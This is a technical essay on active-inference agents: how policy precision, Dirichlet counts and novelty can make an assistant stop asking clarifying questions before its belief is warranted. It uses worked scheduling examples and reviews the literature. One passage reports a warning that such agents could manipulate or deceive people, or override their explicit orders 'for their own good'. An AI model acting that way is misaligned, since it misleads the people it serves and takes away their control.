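# How precision, Dirichlet counts and fading novelty make active-inference agents stop asking too early

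## How an active-inference agent decides to ask, and when it stops

Active inference is a framework in which an agent uses one probabilistic model to perceive, learn and choose actions. It grew out of theoretical neuroscience in the mid-2000s, extending the idea that the brain works by Bayesian inference, and researchers in robotics and machine learning have since adopted it. The agent ranks its plans by a score that counts both the outcomes a plan should bring about and what the agent should learn along the way. Curiosity is therefore part of the score itself, whereas many other theories of decision-making add it as a bonus on top of reward.

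This makes the framework attractive for machines that serve people, because an agent that does not know what a person wants has a reason to ask before it acts. As the agent's belief becomes firmer, the credit for learning shrinks, and eventually asking no longer scores better than acting. The agent is right to stop asking then if it had good reasons for its belief, but if the belief became firm too quickly, the agent acts on a mistaken idea of the person's wishes and its score gives it no incentive to check.

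### The agent and its model

Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, set out the discrete form of the framework, in which time runs in steps and everything the agent can meet with comes from a finite list. At each step the world is in some hidden state. The agent cannot see the state; it receives an observation that depends on it, and it can take actions that change it. The agent's model of all this consists of

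- the likelihood, A, which gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state;
- the transitions, B, which give the probability of each next state after each action;
- a starting belief, D, about the first state;
- a preference distribution over observations, which gives high probability to the observations that the agent should bring about;
- the policies, which are the sequences of actions open to it.

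When the agent does not know the probabilities in A, B or D, it estimates them with Dirichlet counts, one for each possible outcome. The ratios between the counts give the estimate, and their sum gives the agent's confidence in it. *pymdp* (2022), the paper behind a software library for such agents, describes the counts as "pseudocounts" of how often the agent expects an outcome before seeing any data. The agent learns by adjusting the counts as observations come in.

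In each cycle, the agent takes in an observation and updates its belief about the hidden state, roughly by Bayes' rule. It then uses its model to predict the states and observations that would follow from each policy, and gives the policy a score, the expected free energy G. Finally, it picks a policy with probability proportional to $e^{-\gamma G}$, where γ is the policy precision. The policy with the lowest G is the most probable, and a higher γ makes the agent pick it more reliably. Some recent work, such as *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), uses $e^{-G}$, which is equivalent to setting γ = 1.

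Friston and colleagues strictly distinguish this model from the process in the world that produces the observations. The agent estimates what a question is worth using only its own model, so an error in the model also causes an error in that estimate.

### Expected free energy

A low G marks a good policy. For a policy π and one future time step τ, *Planning and navigation as active inference* splits the score into three parts:

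$$G(\pi,\tau)= -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln P(o_\tau)\right]}_{\text{preferred outcomes}} -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln Q(s_\tau\mid o_\tau,\pi)-\ln Q(s_\tau\mid\pi)\right]}_{\text{state information gain}} -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln Q(A\mid s_\tau,o_\tau,\pi)-\ln Q(A)\right]}_{\text{novelty}}$$

Here P(o) is the preference distribution, Q denotes the agent's beliefs, and the expectations are over what the agent predicts under the policy. A policy's total score is the sum of its scores at each time step.

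The term for preferred outcomes is a penalty, which is high when the policy is expected to lead to observations that have low probability under the preference distribution. State information gain is how much the next observation is expected to shift the agent's belief about the hidden state. Novelty is the expected shift in its belief about a parameter, which is a probability the agent is still estimating. The formula above includes novelty only for the likelihood; *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) has a second novelty term for the transitions. Both kinds of information are measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An error-free answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds carries ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

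Many papers group the same terms differently. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) shows that preferred outcomes and state information gain together equal expected cost plus expected ambiguity. Expected cost is the divergence between predicted and preferred observations, and ambiguity is the uncertainty about the observation that remains once the state is fixed. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) likewise writes G as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty, but measures risk on states instead of observations. Adding an ambiguity term to the three-part formula above therefore counts the same uncertainty twice. Friston and colleagues' 2017 formula has no separate novelty term, which matters for an agent whose questions are about a parameter.

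### A scheduling assistant

This example uses a hypothetical assistant and made-up numbers. The assistant schedules meetings for one person. It can put a meeting in the morning or the afternoon, or it can first ask the person, who then has to stop what they are doing to answer.

The usual test case in the literature is a T-maze, which Nuijten and colleagues also use. The agent starts at a junction, the reward lies in one of two arms, and a detour to a cue reveals which arm it is. The detour brings no reward itself, so its appeal is the information. Asking a person a question corresponds to visiting the cue, but extending results from mazes to people is an inference. People misspeak, change their minds and dislike interruptions, whereas the cue is reliable and can be revisited without bothering anyone.

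In version A of the example, the person wants mornings on some share of days, and the assistant does not know that share. Each question reveals the person's wish for one day. We assume that day has no meeting to place, so the assistant learns only about the share from the answer. It keeps one count for mornings and one for afternoons, and each answer adds one to a count. Because the share is a parameter, the whole value of a question is its novelty. An assistant whose formula leaves out novelty would have no reason to ask, however little it knew.

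In version B, the person always wants mornings or always wants afternoons, but gives the wrong answer, say, one time in five. The wish is a hidden state that never changes. If the assistant knows the error rate, it has no parameter left to learn, so the value of a question comes entirely from state information gain.

The first question is worth about 0.19 nats in both versions if the assistant starts version A with one count on each side and version B with even odds. After that, the two versions differ. In version B, enough answers bring the assistant close to certainty about the wish. In version A, it can know the share to three decimal places and still misplace meetings, because the share does not determine what the person wants on a particular day. That remaining doubt is no reason to ask more questions about the share.

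### When a question stops paying

The assistant favours asking when asking has a lower G than acting at once. Suppose that it has no preference among the possible answers and that its preference distribution prices an interruption at c nats. Then it asks as long as

$$I_t > c$$

where $I_t$ is the information, state information gain plus novelty, that the next answer should give. It stops at the first step where this fails for every question it could put.

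*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) derives the inequality for agents that may ask a user, search or call a tool before doing a task. Let H be the entropy of the agent's present belief. An answer is expected to reduce it to $H - I_t$, but asking adds a penalty λc, where c measures tokens or effort and λ converts them into nats. The expected total is therefore $H - I_t + \lambda c$ if the agent asks and H if it doesn't, so asking lowers the total exactly when $I_t > \lambda c$.

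In version B, each question carries a penalty of 0.1 nats. The first question is worth 0.193 nats, so the assistant asks it. When the person answers "mornings", the assistant's belief that they prefer mornings rises to 80%. A second question is then worth 0.126 nats, so the assistant asks again. A second "mornings" raises the belief to 94%. A third question would be worth only 0.045 nats, less than the penalty, so the assistant stops asking and starts placing meetings. If the second answer had contradicted the first, the belief would have returned to 50% and the assistant would have kept asking.

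Whether the assistant asks a question depends on the penalty for asking, which is 0.1 nats here. The assistant's model treats an undisturbed person and an interrupted one as two different observations, and the penalty is the difference between their log probabilities under the preference distribution. A penalty of 0.1 nats means that the distribution makes an undisturbed person about 1.1 times as probable as an interrupted one. Whoever writes the preference distribution therefore sets the penalty, even if unintentionally, and *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that the field has largely overlooked how to specify that distribution.

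Researchers disagree about how much of a problem this is. Sajid and colleagues hold that active inference needs no parameter to weigh curiosity against reward, since both are pieces of a single quantity, although they grant that the precision of various priors plays an analogous role. That concession seems to give away most of the point. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, observe that the framework trades information against reward at an exchange rate which the core theory leaves unspecified. A shared unit does not fix how many nats an interruption is worth. (They call the exchange rate a precision. It weighs one part of G against another, so it is a different quantity from policy precision, which multiplies all of G alike.)

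In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that picks the query with the highest value of $\beta_t I_t$ minus expected cost, where $\beta_t$ is a curiosity coefficient. They prove that the agent's belief converges on the truth if the initial uncertainty is finite, the observations can tell the hypotheses apart, and $\beta_t$ is at least the smallest ratio of expected cost to information among the available queries. Below that threshold, the agent may keep choosing low-cost actions that give it no information. This threshold is the stopping inequality rearranged, and $\beta_t$ has to meet it at every step. $I_t$ falls as the agent becomes more certain, so a coefficient that was large enough for the first question may be too small for the third.

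Information gain is also only a proxy for better decisions, which are the purpose of asking. Dutta and colleagues give a second rule that measures this purpose directly: ask when the expected drop in decision loss exceeds the penalty for asking. This rule ignores facts that would not change the decision, such as the person's favourite colour. Applied one question at a time, however, it can stop very early. After a single "mornings" in version B, the assistant would misjudge the wish with probability 20%. One more answer can at most bring the odds back to even, so it cannot improve the decision, and its expected effect on the error is exactly zero. Under this rule, the assistant therefore stops. But if it asks again, and asks a third time only when the second answer contradicts the first, it asks 1.32 further questions on average and cuts the chance of error to 10.4%. Plain information gain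 handles this case correctly, because it assigns the second question a value of 0.126 nats.

Dutta and colleagues state that a good question for one step may not belong to the best overall plan. For a version of Twenty Questions, they compute the best full sequence by dynamic programming and measure how much worse one-step choices perform by comparison.

They also ran a small test of clarifying questions. A language model had to write product descriptions in a style that the user had not specified: formal or friendly, short or medium, bullets or paragraph. A separate rule chose which of these to ask about, based on uncertainty per token, and stopped asking when that ratio fell below a cut-off. With the best setting, which allowed at most two questions, the model passed the automatic checks on 37.5% of 24 held-out tasks, against about 4% for a model that asked nothing, and used roughly twice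 as many tokens. Simulated users gave the answers, always truthfully, so the result is better evidence for weighing uncertainty against tokens than for how people respond to being asked.

### Premature certainty

An agent that stops asking has not necessarily made a mistake. The assistant in version B stops when its belief reaches 94%, and about one time in 17 the wish turns out to be the other one. Those errors are bad luck, because two agreeing answers justify a 94% belief and another question would have been worth less than the penalty for asking it.

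Premature certainty is a state in which the agent stops asking when its belief is wrong, or firmer than the evidence warrants, and further questions would have been worth asking. Whether they were worth asking depends on the answers the agent had when it stopped, the real error rate of those answers and the real stakes. This test covers plans of several questions as well as the single next one. It excludes hindsight because otherwise every unlucky stop would count as premature.

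Now suppose the person still errs one time in five, but the assistant's model puts the error rate at one in fifty. After a single "mornings", its belief jumps to 98%. It then values a second question at 0.067 nats, less than the 0.1 needed to justify asking, and stops. With the correct error rate, its belief would be 80% and a second question would be worth 0.126 nats, so it would ask again. The assistant followed its stopping rule correctly but applied it to a belief that was too firm. It can't detect this error itself, because it values the next question with the same model that made it too sure.

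Designers sometimes guard against overconfident beliefs. In the product-description test, Dutta and colleagues used a 12% user error rate in the belief update, even though the simulated users never erred.

Version A can fail in the same way if its belief about the share is too narrow for the number of days it is based on. It also has a problem of its own, because novelty shrinks faster than the error in the estimate, as Kandemir and Çelikok show. An overconfident belief is harmless, though, when little depends on it. If the assistant has only one unimportant meeting left to place, further questions would not justify the interruption, so stopping is not premature even if the belief is overconfident.

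### Curiosity about the person

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the hope that such an agent would ask people what they want. The paper is a roadmap for AI systems that learn a model of the world, including other agents and their preferences. It calls an agent empathetic if the agent holds beliefs about the mental states of others. Because other minds are part of the uncertain world, and expected free energy rewards reducing uncertainty about the world, an empathetic agent is "naturally curious" about other agents. In an unfamiliar setting, the agent puts this curiosity first until it has enough information to pursue its goals safely. The paper's example is an AI assistant that begins with clarifying questions about a request.

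The argument gives a sound reason to start asking questions but much less guidance on when to stop. In practice, asking "until the agent has enough information" means asking until, by the agent's own model, another question is worth less than the penalty for asking it. The agent can reach that point before it has enough information.

Da Costa and colleagues describe the proposal as "necessarily conceptual". A practical version would need agents that can represent others whose models of the world differ from their own, which they call "a capability that remains to be developed". Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, have since built a small part of that capability. Their agent keeps its own beliefs and goals separate from those it ascribes to another agent, and uses both to plan. On a grid of nine cells, two ordinary agents that had to swap corners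 both headed through the centre, collided and got stuck. When one of them could predict the other's route, it went round. This shows that keeping the two sets of beliefs and goals separate can work in a small simulation. It offers no evidence about asking, though, because the other party was a simulated agent and the method is designed to work without communication.

Da Costa and colleagues also warn that empathy alone does not guarantee benevolence or safety. A competitor or an adversary profits from a good model of its opponent too, and may use it to manipulate or deceive. Even a benevolent agent of this kind might deceive people for their own good, or override their explicit orders. For that reason they suggest limiting what such agents can do until they understand well enough what benefits the people they serve. (What an agent gains by leaving a decision to the person is a separate question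 from what it gains by asking.)

So curiosity about a person's wishes does not by itself make the agent serve that person. That depends on the agent's own preference distribution. The person's preferences are facts that the agent tries to infer. In the scheduling example, they are in the hidden state of version B and the unknown share of version A, and answers change the agent's belief about them. The agent's preference distribution, by contrast, scores outcomes. For the assistant, it should favour the observation "the meeting suits the person", whatever the time. In Da Costa and colleagues' sketch of a harm-avoiding robot, the designer likewise writes a distribution that favours low harm to the person, and the robot has to infer how much harm the person is suffering.

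Confusing the person's preferences with the assistant's own removes the reason to ask. If a designer writes "mornings" into the assistant's preference distribution, the assistant will place morning meetings and learn nothing useful from the person's answers. Learning could cause a subtler version of this confusion. Sajid and colleagues count it as a strength that an active-inference agent can learn its own preferences from the outcomes it finds it can achieve. After placing many afternoon meetings in a row, an assistant with that ability might come to prefer them for their own sake. This is an inference from the mechanism; their simulations use a frozen-lake game and involve no people. Even an assistant with the right kind of preferences may ask too little if it holds them too sharply, because a strongly preferred outcome can outweigh any amount of information while the assistant is still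 quite unsure what the person wants.

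## Policy precision and the probability of asking

An agent that always chose the policy with the lower expected free energy, $G$, would follow the stopping rule exactly. Agents that draw their policy with probability proportional to $e^{-\gamma G}$ sometimes ask another question when acting has the lower $G$, and sometimes act when asking does. Policy precision, γ, controls how often this happens.

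This choice rule is a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the agent has only two policies, one that asks and one that acts, it reduces to

$$P(\text{ask})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma\,(G_{\text{ask}}-G_{\text{act}})}}$$

The table below gives the probability that the agent asks when acting beats asking by 0.5 nats (middle column) and when asking beats acting by the same margin (right-hand column).

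| γ | P(ask) if acting is better by 0.5 nats | P(ask) if asking is better by 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

High precision makes the agent almost certain to ask when asking has the better score, and almost certain not to when it has the worse one. Precision therefore amplifies a preference already present in the scores. At γ = 0 the two policies are equally likely, and raising γ makes the one with the better score more likely. If a very precise agent stops asking too early, the error is in G or in the beliefs used to compute it, and precision has only removed the chance that the agent asks by accident.

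The scheduling assistant of version B follows its stopping rule reliably only when precision, γ, is high. Its first question is worth 0.093 nats more than the penalty, and its third, after two agreeing answers, is worth 0.055 nats less. At γ = 1, the assistant would ask the first question 52% of the time and the third 49% of the time, so the rule would barely affect its behavior. At γ = 100, it would ask the first 99.99% of the time and the third 0.4% of the time.

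Whether accidental questions help depends on what the assistant can still do after acting. If it makes one choice a day, can still ask tomorrow after acting today, and scores acting 0.5 nats better than asking, it waits an average of 2.6 days for its next question at γ = 1, 8.4 days at γ = 4, and about eight years at γ = 16. If its score is wrong because its belief is too firm, accidental questions may be its only way of finding out. A softmax never gives a policy zero probability, so the assistant will eventually ask if γ and the gap stay bounded, but for most purposes an eight-year wait is close to never asking.

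Now suppose that acting is final, as when the assistant sends out invitations that it can't recall. Low precision then becomes the danger. If asking is better by 0.5 nats at ten steps in a row, the agent gets through all ten without acting 0.9% of the time at γ = 1, 28% at γ = 4 and 99.7% at γ = 16. So turning precision down is no general cure for premature certainty. (Which settings to choose is a matter for later.)

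Low precision also makes the result depend on which policies the designer listed. Friston and colleagues' simulated maze agent has ten policies, four of which begin with a visit to the cue. If it sampled a policy with γ near zero, it would start at the cue about 40% of the time, whatever it believed. Adding ten policies that skip the cue would halve that figure without changing the scores of the original ten.

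### Other quantities called precision

Papers on active inference use the word "precision" for several quantities, and some of them can change the verdict itself.

Likelihood precision, or sensory precision, is how reliably an observation indicates the hidden state. It is a property of the likelihood A and affects asking through the information gain. An assistant that thinks the person errs one time in fifty values its first question at 0.60 nats, about three times as much as an assistant that thinks the person errs one time in five. After one answer, the assistant that expects more errors values the next question more.

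The precision of preferences is how sharply the preference distribution favours some observations over others. Friston and colleagues write that the balance between exploring and exploiting depends on it. In one simulation they set it to zero by making all outcomes equally desirable, and their agent went to the cue on every trial and then avoided the arms where the reward might be. Preference precision differs from policy precision, γ, though the two are easy to confuse because raising either makes an agent look more single-minded. Their effects differ when information and preferences favour different actions. For example, the assistant's second question offers 0.126 nats of information against a penalty of 0.1. Doubling the precision of its preferences raises the penalty to 0.2, so the assistant favours acting now. Doubling γ instead would double both the information term and the penalty,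 so it would still favour asking.

After the agent adds up the probabilities of all policies that begin with the same action, some implementations pass these sums through a second softmax, controlled by an action temperature, before choosing. Friston and colleagues don't use this parameter. Their agent averages the next outcome over its policies and takes the action whose outcome is closest to that average. If its only options were asking and acting, it would always choose the more probable one, even at γ = 1. The percentages above apply to agents that sample a policy and carry it out.

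γ does affect which policy is most probable in one case, when the agent has habits. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, represent habits by adding a separate prior over policies to the softmax. Precision multiplies G but not this prior. If an agent's habit favours acting over asking by nine to one, but G favours asking by 0.5 nats, the agent asks 15% of the time at γ = 1 and 99.7% of the time at γ = 16. Low precision makes this agent ask less often because the habit then outweighs the advantage of asking in G.

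Changing γ need not change what the agent has learned. FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2015), in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*, treat dopamine as the brain's signal for the precision of beliefs about actions. When they simulated a loss of dopamine, performance suffered but learning did not, although simulated excitation of the dopamine neurons did drive learning. Changes in precision would affect learning more in an agent that learns about a person mainly by asking than in theirs, since precision affects which answers it hears (this is an inference from the choice rule).

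### How an agent estimates its own precision

A designer can fix γ or let the agent infer it. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* argues for inferring it, because an agent needs to know what it wants, how to get it, and how much to trust its ranking of policies, and that trust should vary with circumstances.

In the 2017 process theory, Friston and colleagues give γ a hyperprior, namely a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate β. Its mean is 1/β, so a high rate means low expected precision. The agent then revises the rate as observations come in:

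1. It computes G for each policy and, with the current γ, the softmax of −γG. Call the resulting probabilities π₀. They reflect only how good each policy looks for the future.
2. It computes F for each policy, the variational free energy, which is high when the policy accounts poorly for what the agent has observed so far. The softmax of −F − γG gives a second set of probabilities, π, that takes the past into account as well.
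3. It compares the average G under the two sets and moves the rate by the difference: $\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta+(\pi-\pi_0)\cdot G$.
4. It sets γ to 1/β_new, recomputes both sets of probabilities, and repeats until the numbers settle. The β on the right-hand side stays at its prior value throughout.

If the observations favour policies with a low G, the average G under π is lower than under π₀, so the rate falls and precision rises. If they favour policies with a high G, precision falls. Friston and colleagues compare the difference between the two averages to a reward prediction error, which many neuroscientists associate with dopamine.

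The policy probabilities π and π₀ differ only through F. Until an observation fits one policy better than another, F is the same for every policy, π equals π₀, and the rate stays at the value the designer set. This is the case when an agent has just met a person and is choosing between asking and acting, so its first decision depends on the prior precision alone.

### Can the update feed on itself?

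The steps above suggest a feedback loop. Evidence that agrees with the favoured policy raises precision, and higher precision makes the agent choose the alternatives, which would include asking, less often. An agent that never tries the alternatives gets little evidence that could favour them.

In the earlier example, acting is ahead by 0.5 nats and the prior precision is 1. Suppose the observations fit the acting policy overwhelmingly, for example because the agent has scheduled a meeting and sees it in the calendar. Solving the equations gives a precision of 1.21, which lowers the softmax probability of asking only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.35, even though the evidence is as strong as it can be.

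The loop is self-limiting because the rise in precision comes from the probability that π₀ still gives to the worse policy, and higher precision reduces that probability. With two policies, the update can raise precision to at most 1.28 times its prior value, however large the gap between the scores. With nine equally bad alternatives instead of one, the limit is about 2.1 times.

The update can also lower precision. If the observations had fitted the asking policy just as overwhelmingly, precision would have dropped to 0.77 and the probability of asking would have risen to 0.40. *The anatomy of choice* shows such a drop in a simulated waiting game. When the game withdrew a low offer after the fourth trial, the agent's precision fell at once and stayed low until the last trial.

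These ceilings assume that the agent returns to the same prior rate each time. In Friston and colleagues' simulations it does, because their agent learns only its counts for the starting state from trial to trial. A designer might prefer to carry the revised rate forward so that the agent learns how confident to be. The gains then compound. Ten rounds of the calendar example take precision from 1 to about 6.8 and the probability of asking from 0.38 to 0.03. The person tells the assistant nothing during those rounds. The assistant's precision rises because it sees its own plan go ahead, which is little evidence of whether the person liked the result.

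A computational shortcut in the same simulations can remove a rare policy from consideration. To save time, the agent stops working out what would happen under any policy whose relative probability is 1/128 or less. If acting is ahead by 0.5 nats, asking falls below that threshold once γ passes about 9.7. This looks efficient in the maze, where the agent visited the cue on the first 20 or so of 32 trials, grew confident about where the reward was, and then went straight there with shorter reaction times. Its confidence was justified because the reward stayed in the same place for nearly the whole run.

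### When simulated agents stop looking

*Deep Active Inference and Scene Construction* (Heins, Mirza and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must repeatedly decide whether to keep looking. It faces four covered squares, two of which hide a patch of moving dots. The two directions of motion together identify one of four scenes, which the agent has to name. It uncovers a square by looking at it, and at each step it either keeps sampling that square or breaks off. By design, breaking off becomes more attractive with every step, and each look lasts at most 20 steps.

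They then varied the likelihood precision so that the dots showed the true direction from about 98% of the time down to about 35% (chance was 25%). They ran 250 trials for each combination of likelihood precision and prior belief. The agent looked longest at dots of intermediate clarity. It left very clear dots early because it needed only a few samples to identify the direction, and it left very noisy dots just as early because each sample gave it little information. At both extremes, few looks lasted more than ten steps.

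The scheduling assistant behaves the same way. It asks fewer questions at an assumed error rate of one in fifty than at one in five. At three in ten it never asks, because even the first question is worth only 0.08 nats, less than the penalty. Applying the dot results to people is an inference, but it gives a reason to be wary when an assistant asks nothing. The assistant may be sure of the answer, or it may rate the person's answers as too unreliable to justify a question.

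Heins and colleagues also gave some agents a strong but wrong prior belief about the scene. When the dots were noisy, the most strongly biased agents named a scene before looking at any square, and they were almost always wrong. When the dots were clear, agents differed little in how long they took to decide. The priors had almost no effect on how long an agent looked at a single square, which depended far more on how clear the dots were.

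None of this tests policy precision, which the paper reports as fixed at 512. At that value, the agent breaks off almost as soon as breaking off scores better. The figure is odd because, with clear dots, "keep sampling" starts out more than ten percentage points more probable than "break sampling" in the paper. If 512 multiplied G, a ten-point lead would correspond to a difference of 0.0004 nats between the scores. The 512 seems more likely to be an action temperature, applied after the agent computes its policy probabilities. Either way, the agent's stopping is close to deterministic, and the results are about what goes into G.

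Psychologists have long studied the same decision with the urn task, also called the beads task. Someone draws beads from one of two urns, one mostly orange and the other mostly blue, and a participant has to say which urn they came from. After each bead, the participant can guess or pay to see another. Friston and colleagues list the task among earlier applications of active inference, citing a 2015 model by FitzGerald and co-authors.

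The standard decision-theoretic treatment has no policy precision and maximises expected reward. Averbeck (2015), in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, worked out the best choice after every bead by reasoning backwards from the last possible draw. For one sequence of beads, it was best to wait for the eleventh bead before guessing when each draw cost 0.005, but to guess after the second when each draw cost 0.025. If draws are free, it is always best to see every bead.

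This makes early stopping hard to interpret. A participant who guesses after two beads may find drawing tedious, may overrate what two beads show, or may have low precision and have guessed by accident. High precision alone can't explain it, because it would make someone who ought to draw eleven beads more likely to draw all eleven. The same is true of an assistant that stops after two questions, and we can't tell the cause from the number of questions.

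### Precision estimated from people's choices

If precision differs between people, it should be possible to estimate it from their choices. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) asked 20 people to choose between pairs of snack lotteries after at least three and a half hours without food. Each lottery held one or more snacks, all equally likely, and at the end each participant received a snack from one of the lotteries they had chosen.

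The researchers fitted each person's preferences and prior precision together. A model with an individual prior precision for each person explained the choices better than one that gave everyone the same gamma prior with a mean of 4. The fitted preferences correlated at 0.90 with the participants' own ratings of the snacks, which is some reassurance that the fit had not simply attributed all the variation in choices to precision.

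The task is suitable for estimating prior precision alone because each choice is independent, so there is no earlier observation for the update to use. It is of little use for studying when people stop asking, because no option gave participants information they could use. Participants tended to prefer lotteries with more kinds of snack, but Schwartenbeck and colleagues interpret this as a wish to keep options open, which they explicitly distinguish from exploring to reduce uncertainty.

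Schwartenbeck and Friston (2016), in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, again use the T-maze, but with a real choice between finding out and committing, because the subject can't leave an arm after entering it. They simulated two groups of eight subjects over 128 trials, with the rate β of the hyperprior differing by a quarter between the groups, and then estimated the rates from the choices alone. They recovered the difference between the groups accurately, and could tell which group a subject belonged to from a model fitted to the others.

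So choices about consulting a cue can in principle reveal how precise a subject is. But all sixteen subjects were simulated with the same kind of model that was then fitted to their choices, which is the easiest case for recovering precision. Schwartenbeck and Friston point out that real people may differ in more than the value of the hyperprior, and some may not infer their precision at all. They also advise checking whether two parameters have similar effects on behaviour before trusting the estimate of either. If a person skips the cue, strong preferences and high precision are the obvious pair to check.

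## How Dirichlet counts harden a belief about a person

Precision controls how closely an agent's actions follow its scores, but the scores depend on the agent's beliefs. In version A of the scheduling example, two numbers, the Dirichlet counts, represent everything the assistant believes about the person's share of morning days. These counts can grow in a way that makes the assistant more certain than the person's answers justify.

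### From answers to counts

Call the unknown share θ. A belief about θ is a curve over the range from 0 to 1, high where the assistant finds a value plausible and low where it doesn't. The counts, which can be any positive numbers, pick out one such curve from a family called the Dirichlet distribution. With a count of $a$ for mornings and $b$ for afternoons, the curve is

$$p(\theta)\propto\theta^{\,a-1}(1-\theta)^{\,b-1}$$

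If both counts are 1, the curve is flat. If both are large, it has a narrow peak. If both are below 1, it is U-shaped, with most of the probability near 0 and 1.

When the person answers "mornings", Bayes' rule multiplies this curve by the probability of that answer, which is θ. The result is $\theta^{a}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, the same kind of curve with $a+1$ in place of $a$. An answer of "afternoons" multiplies the curve by $1-\theta$, which adds one to $b$. The assistant therefore needs to store only the tally, not the answers. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives this update for any number of outcomes.

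Writing N for the total count $a+b$, the mean and variance of the belief are

$$m=\frac{a}{N},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\theta)=\frac{m(1-m)}{N+1}$$

When the agent needs a single value for a probability, it can use the mean, as in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026). An assistant with counts of 2 and 1 therefore makes the same prediction about tomorrow as one with counts of 200 and 100. They differ in how they respond to the next answer (and in how much they expect to learn from it). If x is 1 for "mornings" and 0 for "afternoons", the new mean is

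$$m_{\text{new}}=m+\frac{1}{N+1}\,(x-m)$$

This fraction, the effective learning rate, is one over the total count after the update. For an assistant that starts with one count on each side, it is 1/3 at the first answer and 1/102 at the hundredth. The first answer moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.67 or 0.33. If the estimate is 0.7 when the hundredth answer arrives, an answer of "afternoons" lowers it by less than 0.007.

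This slowing down is correct as long as the share is fixed and the answers are independent. Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025) write in *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* that earlier observations have more weight because the counts are still small. This describes how far each observation moves the estimate when it arrives. After a hundred answers, each has equal weight in the estimate, because the tally is the same whatever order they came in. Order does matter if the agent acts on the belief halfway through, or if it has to infer the thing it is counting, as the agent in their simulation did.

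### One answer under three priors

The designer has to choose the starting counts before the first question. The table shows the effect of one answer of "mornings" under three choices, each starting from an estimate of 0.5.

| Starting count on each side | Estimate after one "mornings" | Standard deviation after it | Unbroken "mornings" needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.985 | 0.09 | 1 |
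| 1 | 0.667 | 0.24 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.04 | 800 |

Counts of 1/64 build in a strong assumption about people, although they look uninformative. Under the U-shaped curve, there is about a 93% probability that the person wants the same time on at least 99 days in 100, and one answer nearly settles which time that is. This suits someone with a fixed habit. But if someone wants mornings on 60% of days, the assistant's estimate after one answer is either 98.5% or 1.5%, both far from 60%.

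A second answer of "afternoons" would correct the mistake by bringing the estimate back to 0.5, but the assistant will only get that answer if it asks again.

Starting counts of 100 encode a belief that the person is almost evenly split, with a share between about 43% and 57%. A designer with records from many similar people might be justified in assuming this. Without such records it is a guess that makes learning slow, because a person who always wants mornings has to say so a hundred times before the estimate reaches 0.667. With starting counts of 1, a single answer is enough to reach that estimate, but the agent risks becoming overconfident after that answer.

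### Starting counts in published agents

Published simulations use a wide range of starting counts. In their 2016 maze simulations, Friston and colleagues gave their agent a count of 8 for starting in each of the two contexts (reward on the left or on the right) and 4 for each ordinary policy. They made the counts for the maze's fixed rules very large so that the agent treated them as known. Sajid and colleagues used 100 for rules their agent should treat as known, 5 for a likelihood it had to learn and 1 for preferences it had to learn. Fisher and colleagues multiplied one likelihood matrix by 1,000 so that new observations would not change it.

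Researchers use large counts to turn learning off. This is harmless when the belief is about the layout of a maze they built themselves, but equally large counts on a belief about a person would make the designer's first guess close to permanent.

The amount each observation adds can also vary. *Active inference and the two-step task*, which models people's choices, lets an outcome add *l* instead of one, and *l* can differ between participants. The estimate depends only on the size of the starting counts relative to *l*. An assistant that starts with one count on each side and adds 64 for each answer also goes to 0.985 after one answer of "mornings". We therefore learn little about an agent from its starting counts unless we also know how much each answer adds.

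Friston and colleagues varied how much experience their agent had before its world changed. This is close to varying the starting counts, because the update treats a count from experience exactly like one set by the designer. Neither they nor Sajid and colleagues varied the starting counts directly.

### Answers that repeat each other

The update multiplies the curve by a new factor for every answer, which is correct only if the answers are independent once the share is fixed. Suppose the assistant asks ten questions in a week when the person has deadlines that make mornings convenient. The answers then have a common cause, so the first answer already contains much of the information in the second.

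If every pair of answers has correlation ρ, the variance of their average contains all the covariances between pairs as well as the individual variances. As a result, n answers carry about as much information on the share as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8, yet the assistant adds ten counts. More questions in the same week hardly help, because even a thousand such answers are worth slightly less than two. Asking in a different week would help much more.

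If seven of the ten answers are "morning" and three are "afternoon", an assistant that started with one count on each side estimates the probability of "morning" at 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Scaling the ten answers down to 1.8 gives an estimate of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.22. This correction is rough, since an exact one needs a model of how weeks differ. The assistant's original estimate is therefore too far from even, and its standard deviation is too small.

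In the extreme case, the answers all repeat the same information. A person says "mornings" in a chat, repeats it in an email and writes it in the calendar, all about the same Tuesday. An assistant that counts each message adds three to the Dirichlet count for mornings, although the person expressed only one preference. The counting rule treats repeats as independent observations, so the designer has to put their common cause into the model, for example as a hidden state for what kind of week the person is having.

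### Counting the agent's own guesses

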